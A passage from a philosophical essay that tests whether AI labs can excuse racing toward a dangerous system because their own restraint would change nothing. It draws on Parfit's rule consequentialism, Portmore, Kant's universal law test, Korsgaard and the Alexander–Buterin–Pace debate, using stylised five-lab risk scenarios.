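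Another commenter imagines that the buttons stop working before Whiff or Poof can identify the other as a cooperator. Two followers of Regan would then never push, while two act consequentialists might both push by luck. Labs could also spend so long checking on one another that somebody builds the dangerous system in the meantime.

### Parfit's last view

Parfit moved towards rule consequentialism late in life. In the first volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of rule consequentialism, contractualism and a revised form of Kant's ethics support the same rules. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. The third volume came out in the week he died in 2017. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, finds three arguments for rule consequentialism near the end of that volume.

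Parfit's first argument is close to Hooker's. Perhaps the most plausible principles of ordinary morality are also the ones whose acceptance would make things go best. If so, rule consequentialism explains why those principles are right, and their plausibility supports rule consequentialism.

In his second argument, Parfit returns to collective harm and considers acts, such as polluting, that make many people very slightly worse off. Most people think an imperceptible pain is too small to matter morally, so the effects of such an act don't easily explain why it is wrong. Parfit came to think that rule consequentialists have a better explanation. The acts are wrong because the best rules forbid them, and those rules are best because of "the combined effects of what we and others together do".

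This restores part of what Parfit gave up in 1988, because he again appealed to joint effects, this time to choose the rules. He was writing about very small effects, not replacement, but the explanation can cover both. If an act's wrongness doesn't depend on its own effects, it doesn't matter whether those effects are tiny or zero.

Parfit's third argument is that what matters most is how well things go. Things would go best if people had the best motives and tried to follow the best rules, so that is what people ought to do. He compares a world of pure act consequentialists with one in which people accept an improved version of ordinary morality. The act consequentialists would do much good, but they would care about everyone equally and so love nobody strongly.

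Hooker asks why Parfit didn't consider a mixed world, in which some people are act consequentialists and others follow the rules. Parfit answered that everyone ought to have the same moral beliefs, because moral truths are the same for everyone. Hooker finds this surprising, since Parfit had long argued that the best beliefs for people to have may not be the true ones.

The backfire version shows why a mixture might be better. Suppose four labs accept the rule, while the most careful lab is an act consequentialist that knows what the others will do. If the four keep the rule, the careful lab will hold back too, since going on would raise the risk from 0% to 20%. If all four break it, the careful lab will go on, because the risk will then be 20% instead of 22%. If it strictly followed the rule instead, the result would be the same in the first case and worse in the second.

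### What reason is there to follow the best rules?

Portmore (2015) argues in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* that people don't always have enough reason to do what rule consequentialism requires. He accepts that an act that does no good by itself can still be worth doing as part of a larger plan. Suppose five miners will survive only if Faisal pushes button A and then button B. Faisal hates the miners and won't push B, so pushing A would achieve nothing. But this doesn't excuse him from pushing A, because he could push both.

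Now suppose Abe controls A and Beatrice controls B. Beatrice won't push her button because she doesn't know she needs to. If Abe can tell her, he has a reason to push A and tell her to push B. If he can't reach her, pushing A would be pointless. Portmore concludes that the good a joint effort would do gives you a reason to play your part only if you can ensure that the whole effort happens.

Rule consequentialism can require people to act without any such reason. In Portmore's main example, a climate disaster is coming, and preventing it would take large sacrifices from nearly everyone. Nobody is making these sacrifices or will, and no individual can affect how likely or how bad the disaster will be. The best code for this world still requires the sacrifices, because the disaster would be far worse than the sacrifices. So one person must make her family worse off for no benefit to anyone.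 Portmore finds this less reasonable than the demands of act consequentialism, which are also severe but at least do some good.

He then looks for other reasons to make the sacrifice. Fairness isn't one, because it would be unfair to bear a burden that everyone else refuses. Anyone asked "What if everyone did that?" can reply that everyone is already doing it. A person could make the sacrifice to express her concern for the environment, but recycling would express it with less sacrifice and do more good. Parfit thought that if an act is morally required, that is itself a reason to do it. Portmore doubts this, and doubts that such a reason would be strong enough even if it existed.

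These replies work less well for a lab. Portmore stipulates that failing to make the sacrifice harms nobody, but in the replacement version, a lab that goes on may build the system that causes the catastrophe, even if another lab would otherwise have built one. The lab also has to answer the charge of complicity. Portmore thinks his individual is not complicit because she makes no difference, stands ready to join in if others show any willingness, and has openly sought commitments from them. A lab could meet the last two conditions by publicly offering to stop if its rivals do and trying hard to get them to agree, but only complaining about its rivals would not be enough.

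A lab may also be more like the Abe who can reach Beatrice. If its rivals would agree to hold back in response to a serious offer, the lab has a reason to make the offer and hold back with them. Portmore's argument excuses only a lab that can't get its rivals to join it in holding back.

Portmore concludes that either rule consequentialism is false or people sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what morality requires. Parfit would have disliked both results, since he believed morality would lose much of its importance if people often had decisive reasons to act wrongly. Hooker calls this objection very important, especially for Parfit, because one of Parfit's main arguments for rule consequentialism was that it deals well with collective harm.

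Parfit replied that the rules should be the ones that are best at different levels of acceptance, and that one of these rules would be not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". If the best code includes this rule, "my holding back changes nothing" can be a defence, at least for a lab that would lose something by stopping and do no other good.

But if Parfit meant "no good whatever" literally, few labs could use this defence. A lab that isn't certain what its rivals will do has some chance of being decisive, so its sacrifice does some expected good. Parfit's exception then wouldn't apply, even where an act consequentialist would judge that the benefits of continuing outweigh that chance.

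## Kant's test: could everyone act on this reason?

A rule consequentialist may still have to accept "it changes nothing" as an excuse if the best rules don't demand sacrifices that do no good. Kant's universalization test, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), offers a way to judge the excuse without considering how much good one person would do by acting differently.

### The formula and its two contradictions

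According to Kant's formula of universal law, you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law. Applying it takes four steps:

1. State your maxim in full. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”*, borrows a pattern from the philosopher Onora O'Neill: in circumstances C, I will do A to achieve E.
2. Imagine that everyone in those circumstances who wants E does A, as if by a law of nature.
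3. Check whether you could still achieve E by doing A. If you couldn't, the maxim leads to a contradiction in conception.
4. If you could, check whether you can will this world along with your other aims. If you can't, the maxim leads to a contradiction in the will.

Kant's example is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and people would "laugh at all such expressions as vain pretenses", so the man couldn't get his loan. His plan works only because other borrowers are honest, so he is making an exception of himself.

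Lenders will go on trusting borrowers whether or not this man cheats one of them, and Kant didn't claim that his one lie would damage the practice of promising. The lying promise is therefore already a case in which one person's act makes no difference to what everyone depends on.

To illustrate a contradiction in the will, Kant imagined a man who never helps anyone. A world of such people could exist, but he thought nobody could will it, because everyone sometimes needs help. Forschler points out that the man's maxim would still achieve its own aim of saving him trouble, but he would lose the help he needs for his other aims. Kant drew two kinds of duty from the two contradictions. Perfect duties forbid particular acts, such as making lying promises. Imperfect duties require people to adopt an end, such as the well-being of others, but leave them some choice about how to pursue it.

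### The developer's maxim

The inefficacy objection gives a developer this maxim: "I will take a dangerous step for its benefits, because my holding back would not prevent the harm." If everyone it applies to acts on it, all five labs go on and the risk of catastrophe is 20%.

The labs can still get the benefits in that world. Four times out of five nothing goes wrong, and they earn their revenue and develop their medicines, although they have to share the market. In the threshold and replacement versions, their excuse is also true when all five labs go on, because no single lab's restraint would prevent the harm. Universal racing therefore does not ruin the racer's plan as universal lying would ruin the liar's, so a contradiction in conception is hard to find.

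In *Eine Kantische Begründung individueller Klimapflichten*, a German essay on individual climate duties, Hollnaicher (2020) argues that some harmful maxims do undermine themselves in this way, even if no single act makes a difference. If everyone drove whenever it was convenient, the damage to the climate would make driving dangerous in many parts of the world, or at least inconvenient. Someone who flies abroad to enjoy nature faces a similar problem. But the result depends heavily on the traveller's purpose, and Hollnaicher concedes that a flight to cool off at the seaside might pass the test while a diving holiday fails.

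Because this stage of the test depends on a lab's purpose, it has the awkward result that a lab that goes on in order to make AI safe is more likely to fail than one that only wants next quarter's revenue. Universal racing clearly works against the safety aim, while the lab that wants revenue will probably get it even if everyone races. In any case, a one in five chance of disaster is much less than the certain failure Kant had in mind. At a risk of 90%, the labs would look more like the lying borrower.

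Passing this stage does little to show that a maxim is good. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, argues that even "Kill other people whenever that would benefit me" passes, because some killings would still succeed if everyone followed it. The same standard also rules out some good acts. During the Second World War, a German civilian might have lied to the police to help Jews escape. If everyone had thought such lies permissible, the police would have stopped believing civilians, and nobody could have saved anyone this way.

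So the Kantian case against the developer depends on whether she could will a world in which every lab takes the step. A catastrophe would kill her and her family and end everything else she cares about. Whether willing a world with that risk involves a contradiction in the will, as it seems to, depends on what she stands to gain. Parfit points out that we can't use the wrongness of racing to show that willing such a world is irrational, since the test is supposed to tell us whether racing is wrong. He also excludes the claim that rational people must care about others. The expected deaths of 1.6 billion people therefore don't settle the matter, though the developer's own prospects might.

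Suppose the rest of a developer's life is worth 1 unit to her if no lab takes the step, and B units if every lab does and nothing goes wrong. With a 20% risk of death, universal racing is worth 0.8 × B to her, which is more than 1 if B is greater than 1.25. So if she expects success to make the rest of her life more than 25% better, she could will that everyone race on purely selfish grounds. Some people expect AI to make them extremely rich or to cure their diseases, so this isn't far-fetched.

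She should also consider that if the labs held back, they might develop the same technology more slowly and safely. If the slower route gave her 90% of the benefit at no risk, it would be worth 0.9 × B to her, which is more than 0.8 × B however large B is.

The wording of her maxim also counts against her. If she thought the benefits were worth a 20% risk, she could say so without adding that her holding back wouldn't prevent the harm. She needs that addition only if the benefits don't justify the risk on their own. In that case she would rather no lab took the step, so she can't rationally will that all of them take it. Joe Carlsmith, who thinks the benefits don't yet justify the risk, is in this position. The maxim therefore fails most clearly for developers who are most sincere in offering the inefficacy excuse.

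This leaves the developer who would be happy for everyone to race. Her maxim may pass, which is hardly to her credit.

### When nobody else keeps the law

A developer whose maxim fails the test may reply that the imagined world is irrelevant, because her rivals won't follow Kant whatever she does. Kant anticipated this reply in the *Groundwork* (4:438), where he describes a kingdom of ends, a community of rational beings who treat one another as ends under shared laws. It would come into existence if everyone followed the maxims that morality prescribes. Kant admits that someone who strictly follows them can't count on everyone else to do the same, or on nature to make her happy. But he says the law still binds her with full force, because it commands categorically.

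A hypothetical imperative is an instruction for getting something you want. "If you want to prevent the catastrophe, hold back" is an example, and it doesn't apply if holding back wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. A categorical imperative doesn't depend on such an aim. For Kant, the borrower can't excuse his false promise by showing that other people's bad debts will ruin the lender anyway, because his duty never depended on whether his honesty would save the lender.

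A Kantian can therefore reject the first premise of the inefficacy objection. The risk of catastrophe gives the lab a reason to hold back even if doing so wouldn't change that risk, because the risk is why nobody could will that every lab go on. But the passage at 4:438 doesn't prove that the lab has this duty. If the maxim passed both stages of Kant's test, the lab would have no such duty in the first place.

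Forschler thinks Kant was wrong to bring in the imaginary world. To apply the formula, I have to suppose that if I adopt a maxim, everyone else will adopt it too. My choices don't have this effect, so the formula shows what would be rational for somebody in a very different position. Forschler thinks morality requires a simpler kind of universality, judging everyone in the same circumstances in the same way. A lab could easily do this by accepting that any lab, competitors included, may go on if its four rivals are certain to.

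This brings the inefficacy objection back in another form. The developer has to choose as if she could stop all five labs, when she can stop only one. A Kantian needs to explain why the developer should care about a choice she doesn't have. Kantians usually answer that the imagined choice shows whether she is treating other people fairly.

### Who is riding on whom?

In *Kantian Free Riding*, Wieland (2024) develops this explanation with the example of a thousand fishers who have agreed to clean up a polluted lake. One of them reasons that if enough of the others do their part, the lake will be clean without him, and if too few do, the fish will die anyway. Either way, his work would be wasted. Wieland assumes that the fisher is right, since one person's cleaning makes no difference to whether the fish survive.

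If everyone reasoned like this, the fish would die and the fisher would lose his living. His plan to enjoy his free time and keep his job works only if enough others do the cleaning. Wieland thinks this is unfair, because the fisher treats himself as more important than the others.

Wieland believes that free riders fail Kant's test, but he worries that innocent people fail it too. Suppose I play tennis on Sunday mornings to avoid waiting for a court. If everyone did this, the courts would be full and my plan would fail, yet I'm doing nothing wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood concluded that only a separate moral principle can distinguish the tennis player from the free rider, which would make the test unnecessary.

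One proposed remedy is to write other people's behaviour into the maxim. "I will play when others don't" passes, because people who all followed it would spread themselves over the week. But so does "I will take a slave when others don't enslave me". Wieland instead proposes asking whether the agent cares what other people prefer. The tennis player would stay at home if too many others wanted the court on Sunday. The fisher's maxim fails because he avoids cleaning even though the others would also rather have the day off.

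Caring about preferences can take effort. Wieland describes a husband who leaves the housework to his wife because she says she prefers to do it. She may have adapted her preferences to an unfair marriage, so he should do his share for a few months and then ask her again.

All five labs would like the benefits of the dangerous step. On Wieland's account, a lab that takes those benefits although the others want them too acts like the fisher, even if its own restraint would achieve nothing. But the account has a gap, because a fisher who doesn't care about the lake faces no contradiction when the lake dies. In *Cooperation* (2024), Wieland argues that such people must still cooperate for the sake of others. This argument would also apply to a developer who doesn't mind a 20% risk of extinction, but it relies on what she owes to other people rather than on a conflict among her own aims.

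The comparison with free riding has a deeper problem. The lab expects its rivals to go on, so it isn't counting on their restraint. Its excuse is the fisher's second one, that the fish will die anyway. Budolfson argues in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that people can't be free riding when there is no successful cooperation to ride on. Deontology is the family of theories, including Kant's, on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results.

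The threshold version of the five-lab example shows how serious this is. If three labs hold back and two go on, the risk is zero, and the two free ride by getting both the safety and the benefits while the other three make the sacrifice. If all five go on, the risk is 20% and nobody is free riding. The charge of unfairness to the other labs therefore applies only when the race is harmless.

A Kantian can still say that a lab in the second case is doing what it couldn't will everyone to do. Parfit notes that Kant imagined wrongdoers whose maxims weren't yet universal, although some bad maxims already are. In a segregated town, a hotel owner who turns away black guests does what every other owner does, and he may be glad that they all do it. In a war of all against all, everyone also acts the same way, but nobody could will that it continue. The AI race resembles the war if it is bad for the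 racers themselves, but for people who expect to profit from it and survive, it is closer to the hotel owners' situation.

Budolfson also argues that deontologists can't easily explain what is wrong with ineffective acts by appealing to harm or complicity. On harm, he points out that Australians eat about as much meat as Americans, but their farmers treat animals less cruelly. He infers that the main causes of the cruelty are producers and government policy rather than individual shoppers. On complicity, he objects that the appeal would make nearly every purchase wrong, because nearly everything people buy depends on oil companies that violate people's rights.

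These arguments are much weaker for frontier labs, which produce the systems, than for their customers and perhaps some of their employees. Budolfson proposes that the more essential harm is to an act, the stronger the reason against it. By this standard, an engineer who trains a dangerous system has a stronger reason to stop than a colleague who runs the payroll.

### Parfit's repairs

Parfit thought Kant's formula worked very well for some collective harms. It works best, he argued, if three things are true:

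1. Many people could act in the way in question.
2. Each act has about the same effect however many people do it.
3. The effects fall on people equally or at random.

Overfishing and pollution can fit this description. Each act may impose only a trivial burden on anyone else, but nobody could will that everyone act this way, because the burdens add up. Parfit thought the formula handled such cases better than act utilitarianism or ordinary principles about harming others.

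The graded version of the five-lab example meets the second condition. The threshold and replacement versions don't, because in each, one lab's step adds all the risk.

When effects vary like this, the formula can misjudge acts that are harmless as long as few people do them. Parfit's example is someone like Kant, who has no children so that he can devote himself to philosophy. If everyone did this, humanity would die out. According to the blog post *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012), which follows the argument through a draft of *On What Matters*, Thomas Pogge replied that we should ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act this way. Most people would still want children. Parfit answered that a fanatic might hold such a maxim whatever others did, and that if everyone were a fanatic, we could all end up as "childless underemployed Icelandic dentists who starved themselves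 to death" (quoted by Wieland).

Parfit first repaired the formula by requiring only that we be able to will that everyone do the same "in similar circumstances, if they can". In the threshold version, this allows two labs to go on if the other three are holding back, because labs that went on only in those circumstances would never create any risk. If all five go on, each fails the test.

Parfit then turned to the opposite problem, that some maxims do good only if enough people follow them. "Never use violence" would be a fine maxim if everyone followed it, but in the 1930s it would have left its followers at the mercy of people who rejected it. The ideal-world objection to rule consequentialism therefore applies to Kant too. Parfit answered that we must be able to will that a maxim be followed by everyone, "and by any other number of people, rather than by no one".

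"Always take the step" fails this stricter test in every version, at least for someone who thinks the benefits aren't worth a 20% risk. "Never take the step" also fails in the backfire and replacement versions. In the backfire version it raises the risk if only the careful lab follows it, and in the replacement version it achieves nothing unless every lab follows it.

In *Responses*, Parfit later described two further changes to the formula. It shouldn't appeal to maxims in the sense of general policies, and it should ask what all of us, rather than each of us, could rationally will. The first change deals with people whose policies are bad but whose acts are often fine. Suppose a chief executive's only policy is to do whatever keeps her company ahead. She couldn't will that everyone adopt it, so on Kant's formula she acts wrongly even when she publishes useful safety research to impress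 customers. Parfit thought an act's wrongness depends instead on what the person is intentionally doing. On this view, if a careful lab and a greedy lab knowingly take the same dangerous step in the same circumstances, either both act wrongly or neither does.

The second change matters more for AI because it removes a defence available to a developer who would be happy for everyone to race. The labs get most of the benefits, while eight billion people share the risk. Under Kant's original formula, the developer need only consider what she herself could will. Under the revised formula, her principle must also be one that a healthy farmer could rationally will, even though he expects almost nothing from AI in return for a 20% risk of death.

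Some people would lose if the labs held back, such as a patient whose only hope is a drug that the dangerous system might discover. But on Parfit's view, people can often rationally choose what is best for everyone even if something else would be better for them. He imagines an earthquake in which rescuers can save either your leg or a stranger's life. You could rationally choose either, but the stranger couldn't rationally choose to die to save your leg. The patient's case is harder because she has far more at stake than a leg. If she could accept restraint for the sake of billions of others, while the farmer couldn't accept the race, restraint is the principle that everyone could will.

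Parfit argued that the revised formula succeeds only because it supports rule consequentialism. Anyone who turned to Kant to avoid comparing the results of rules may feel that, on Parfit's view, they still have to compare them.

### A duty with latitude

In a 2019 article on harms to which each person contributes imperceptibly, Maike Albertzart argues that Parfit's revisions of Kant are unnecessary and make collective action harder to understand. Kant's imperfect duties can already cover such contributions. Hollnaicher explains that Albertzart and Tim Henning derive duties to act on climate change from the requirement that everyone make other people's well-being one of their ends. You can't sincerely have this end and leave all the work of protecting people to others.

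This solution doesn't need a threshold or a count of who else is contributing, and it suits an individual who can help in many small ways. Philosophers dispute how much freedom it leaves. Galvin, in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, defends the view that people may sometimes pass up a chance to help in order to pursue their own interests, which rigorists deny. Freedom in how to help people doesn't obviously include permission to endanger them, so a lab may not be able to use Galvin's view to justify taking the dangerous step while it pays for safety research. A duty not to endanger people is more like Kant's perfect duties.

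Even rigorists would struggle to derive a duty of lone restraint from beneficence in the replacement version. A person who cares about others has some reason to make even an imperceptible contribution, but a lab that holds back while four rivals go on contributes nothing to anyone's safety. If it has made people's safety its end, it will look for something that works better, such as persuading the other four. Albertzart's answer therefore suits Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every bowl, better than it suits a lab whose rivals will build whatever it leaves unbuilt.

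One Kantian proposal for the climate avoids this reliance on results. *A Kantian Justification of Fair Shares Climate Ethics and Imperfect Duties* (2026) argues for an imperfect duty to keep one's emissions to an equal share. Because Kant focuses on the agent's will, doubts about whether one person's emissions cause any harm don't undermine the duty. For the labs, an equal share depends on how much dangerous development can safely continue in total. In the threshold version, two labs can continue without any risk, so the five could take turns. In the replacement version, the safe number is zero, so each lab's share is zero, even if the other four have taken more than theirs.

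## Whether the rule may depend on what rivals do

A lab can accept rule consequentialism or Kant's test and still go on, by arguing that its rule already takes the other labs into account. Its rule might be to hold back as long as rivals do, or to let the most careful lab lead, rather than to let anyone take a dangerous step whenever they like. Everyone could accept rules like these, so the question becomes which conditions a rule may contain.

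Three rules cover most of what the labs and their critics propose:

1. The unconditional rule: hold back whatever others do.
2. The conditional rule: hold back only if the others do.
3. The careful-lab rule: go on if you are more careful than your rivals.

SURA is the unconditional rule. Mowshowitz comes close to it when he calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong because of the kind of act it is. But he allows that there could be a very good reason to continue, and the other two rules are attempts to supply one.

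### The three rules on five labs

The unconditional rule is the same as the rule "do not take the step", so it removes the whole risk if all five labs follow it, but problems arise when only some do.

If all five labs follow the conditional rule, either they all hold back because each sees the other four doing so, and the risk is 0%, or they all go on because each sees its rivals going on, and the risk is 20%. Every lab complies with the rule in both cases. A mixture can't last, because any lab holding back would see a rival going on and join it.

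This makes the conditional rule hard to test. Kant asks us to imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim, but two worlds fit that description, one in which all the labs hold back, which a developer can happily will, and one in which they all race. A rule consequentialist has to guess which outcome the rule would produce. If each were equally likely, the expected risk would be 10%, which is worse than under the unconditional rule at full acceptance. But if one lab rejects both rules in the replacement version, the risk is 20% whichever rule the other four follow, and under the conditional rule they at least avoid a useless sacrifice.

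The effect of a conditional rule depends on how many rivals must hold back before a lab has to do the same. Suppose two labs will go on regardless and three follow the rule. If the rule tells them to hold back only when all their rivals do, the three go on as well. If it tells them to hold back when at least two rivals do, each of the three can hold back because of the other two, and in the threshold version the risk falls to zero. But all five labs would also comply with this looser rule if they all went on, and the same is true of any rule that makes a lab wait for at least one other. Some lab has to act without waiting, as in Irving's conditional pause, or the labs have to identify one another as willing, as Regan's theory requires.

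The labs also need to know what their rivals are doing. Suppose all five are holding back, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has started again. Each lab watches four rivals, so together they make 20 such judgments. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under the strict conditional rule, a single error is enough to restart the race. If a lab resumed only when it thought at least three rivals had, the chance of any lab resuming by mistake would be about 0.2%. Irving doubts that companies will act on this sort of evidence. He argues that a conditional promise to pause isn't simply easier to get than a pause, because the company has to commit to acting on ambiguous signs of what others will do.

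The wording of the rule determines what a lab should do when it lacks good evidence. "Hold back unless you have strong evidence that others are going on" and "hold back only if you have strong evidence that others are holding back" require the same thing of a lab that knows everything. But if none of the five labs knows anything about its rivals, they all hold back under the first wording, for a risk of 0%, and all go on under the second, for a risk of 20%.

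The careful-lab rule does badly even if every lab judges its own care correctly, because exactly one lab then goes on, and one is enough for the full 20% in the replacement and backfire versions. Under the rule, that lab never has to stop, even when all the others have. Labs are also poor judges of their own care. If all five think they are the most careful, all five go on. If each has an even chance of thinking so, independently of the rest, at least one will go on 31 times out of 32.

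Scott Alexander would prefer everyone to stop, so his position is less crude than this. A fairer statement of it combines the last two rules: a lab should hold back if the others do, and if they won't, it should go on only if it is more careful than they are. If every lab judges itself correctly, the four less careful labs hold back in any case. The most careful lab sees this and holds back too, so the risk is 0%. The conditional rule, by contrast, can leave all five racing.

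Two mistaken or disputed judgments are enough to undermine the combined rule. If two labs each think they are the most careful, each can go on because the other is going on. If all five think so, the combined rule has the same effect as the conditional rule, and the labs can again race without breaking it.

| What all five labs follow | Graded | Threshold | Replacement | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
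| Unconditional rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional rule, all holding back | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional rule, all going on | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Careful-lab rule, one lab thinks it is the most careful | 4% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Careful-lab rule, all five think so | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Combined rule, every lab judges correctly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined rule, two labs think they are the most careful and race each other | 8% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

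### A reason that makes itself true

Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that developers should delay AI systems that may merit moral consideration until they know how to align them without mistreating them. One objection is that less scrupulous companies would build such systems anyway. Bradley and Saad call this rationale self-fulfilling when every company acts on it.

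A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. When all five labs go on because each expects the others to, each has predicted its rivals correctly. But if they had all expected restraint, they would have held back, and that prediction would have been correct too.

The charge fails if some rival would continue whatever the others did. In the replacement version, one such rival keeps the risk at 20%, and the other four labs' belief in this fact didn't make it true. So a lab that offers this rationale should be able to name a rival that would continue after everyone else had stopped, and explain how it knows. Watching the race won't show whether such a rival exists, because all five labs continue in either case.

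### Buterin and the Golden Rule

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses Alexander's own earlier writing to attack Plan C. His *Contra Scott on SURA* quotes an essay in which Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of people who are right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric weapons because they work equally well for anyone. Alexander warned that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope to win by coincidence.

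Buterin thinks Plan C is the exact opposite of these ideals. He compares it to a post by an American technology entrepreneur whose tone he finds domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's tone is careful and reluctant, but Buterin says both plans make basically the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it before the bad guys do. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, since chips and fast research help a reckless lab as much as a careful one.

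Buterin also questions how much a lab should trust its belief that it is on the right side. In many conflicts, both sides sincerely believe they are right, and both have good grounds. If that is typical, someone who shows no mercy because they are sure they are right may be destroying something just as worthwhile. He says that imposing your own idea of justice in this way starts to look indistinguishable from selfishness. He claims only medium confidence in all of this.

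The argument works against a rule that lets each lab grade itself, but it doesn't show that all labs are equally careful. One may be safer than the rest. If impartial auditors could measure care, a lab might be able to will that whichever lab they ranked the most careful should lead, even if it came fourth itself. A lab could therefore check its own sincerity by asking whether it would stand aside if the auditors preferred a competitor. A lab that would dispute the ranking is following the rule "go on if you are us", and it could hardly will that all its rivals follow that rule.

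### Parties, armies, bombs and websites

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander rejects the idea that when bargaining fails, everyone should press the better side to surrender. Pace quotes Alexander's four analogies and answers with four of his own. Alexander admits that none of his analogies is perfect. They need to match a race in which any winner, even a well-meaning one, may cause the catastrophe.

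Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly and include many bad people. If good citizens stopped voting for the Democrats, or their candidates dropped out halfway through the race, the Republicans would win. This resembles the backfire version, where the risk is 20% with the careful lab and 22% without it. But an election always puts somebody in office, whereas nobody has to build superintelligence. A closer match would be an election in which the office would stay empty if both parties withdrew, and either party would have about a one in five chance of destroying the country once in power. A voter might still prefer the 20% party to the 22% party, but she would also ask whether either should be running.

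He also wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. Ukraine's reason for fighting isn't self-fulfilling, because the invader would keep attacking if Ukraine stopped. A lab with an equally determined rival can make the same argument. But the lab's victory could itself be the disaster it is trying to prevent, whereas Ukraine's would not be. Suppose Ukraine could win only by using a weapon with a 20% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and Russia was about to use one with a 22% chance. Ukraine's weapon would be less risky by 2 percentage points, but people in Brazil and Indonesia could still object that they hadn't been consulted.

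Pace replaces Alexander's defending army with a militia. You are the government of Mexico, and some drug cartels are arming to overthrow you. Another group of citizens starts arming to overthrow you before the cartels can, and promises that it will then arrest them and restore democracy. Unlike the army in Alexander's example, these protectors are doing the very thing they warn against. Pace then supposes that you have already foiled the cartels, and asks whether you would reward the second group or arrest it too. You would arrest it, because the cartels were its only excuse and you have dealt with them. A government that can arrest both groups is also roughly what Alexander wants from Plan A. He and Pace disagree about what to do when no such government steps in.

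Alexander's closest comparison is to nuclear weapons. He would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but he doesn't think any country should give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The comparison fits in that AI also threatens everyone and an agreement would be better for all sides. But a missile can deter enemies for decades without being fired, while a lead in AI shrinks as rivals catch up, and Plan C ends with the lab releasing its system. The comparison also overstates what a lab would give up. A lab that stops training more powerful models can keep the ones it has, which is closer to a weapons freeze than to disarmament.

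In Pace's nuclear example, firing more than 100 warheads would darken the sky, kill all crops and end humanity. Badistan is secretly building an arsenal large enough to threaten this, so that it can seize power. Thirdistan finds out and races to make the same threat first, so that it can then disarm Badistan. The example restores the danger from the well-meaning side, but Pace again assumes that you have disrupted Badistan's plan before you decide about Thirdistan. It also involves deliberate threats, while the labs mostly fear an accident.

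Alexander's last example is Twitter, which he hates and wishes nobody would use. He stays because he thinks bad people would dominate the public square if good people left. The analogy fits an engineer at a lab better than the lab itself. One more user hardly makes the site worse and can argue with the others, but a frontier lab is more like the company that runs the site. Pace therefore imagines TwitBook, a platform so addictive that its users are dying. Some worried people build FaceSpace, which is just as deadly, and plan to make it safe once everyone has joined.

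Pace keeps the rival in this example, which makes it harder for Alexander to dismiss. Joining FaceSpace might be sensible if its users would otherwise be on TwitBook and the repair was likely to work. But the founders have to expose everyone to the danger before they can fix it. Plan C is less reckless on this point because the careful lab is supposed to do its safety work before release, though it still has to build the dangerous system first.

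Pace finally describes an employee whose AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device, like its competitor, arguing that its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. The analogy is weak because AI might cure diseases and a doomsday device can't, and because Pace assumes, by writing "slightly", that the extra care makes little difference. The employee might well quit in disgust if the company lowered the risk from 22% to 20%, but quitting would be much harder to defend if it lowered the risk from 90% to 20%.

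### Korsgaard's murderer at the door

All of Alexander's examples involve opponents who won't behave well, and Kantians also debate how to treat such people. In 1797 Kant wrote that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Many readers take this as proof that something is badly wrong with his ethics. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's formula of universal law permits the lie.

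Her argument depends on what the murderer believes. He usually conceals his purpose, so he assumes that you take him for an ordinary visitor. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect you to tell him the truth, so the lie would still work, unlike the borrower's false promise.

Kant's formula of humanity, which forbids treating anyone merely as a means, is stricter. The murderer has no chance to consent to being deceived, so the lie violates this formula. Korsgaard concluded that Kantians need two levels of principle. The formula of humanity describes how people should live together and remains the goal. When following it would make you a tool of someone else's evil, you may fall back on the formula of universal law, which you must obey even then. She took the model from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished principles for a society in which everyone acts justly from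 principles for dealing with injustice.

A lab could use this to defend a rule of holding back among labs that also hold back and following a lower standard with labs that don't. But the lower standard still includes the universalization test. Lying to murderers passes because the lie still protects the friend when everyone lies in such cases. The maxim "Go on when rivals are reckless, in order to keep people safe" does worse, because if all five labs think their rivals reckless and act on it, they produce the 20% risk that each wanted to prevent.

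The lie also affects only the murderer and the friend it saves, while a lab that takes a dangerous step imposes the risk on eight billion people, nearly all of whom have wronged no one. The murderer is clearly guilty, but a rival lab may be continuing only because it fears the first.

Korsgaard's position could justify more modest measures, such as hiding research from a rival that would misuse it. Even these have limits, because the aim is still to get back to a world in which everyone can follow the higher standard. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant similarly ruled out the wartime use of assassins, poisoners and other methods that would make trust impossible in a later peace. By the same reasoning, a lab that wants a joint pause one day would have to avoid misleading its rivals about whether it was willing to stop.

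### What the labs have written down

Some labs' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says an earlier version committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy because of what it calls a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

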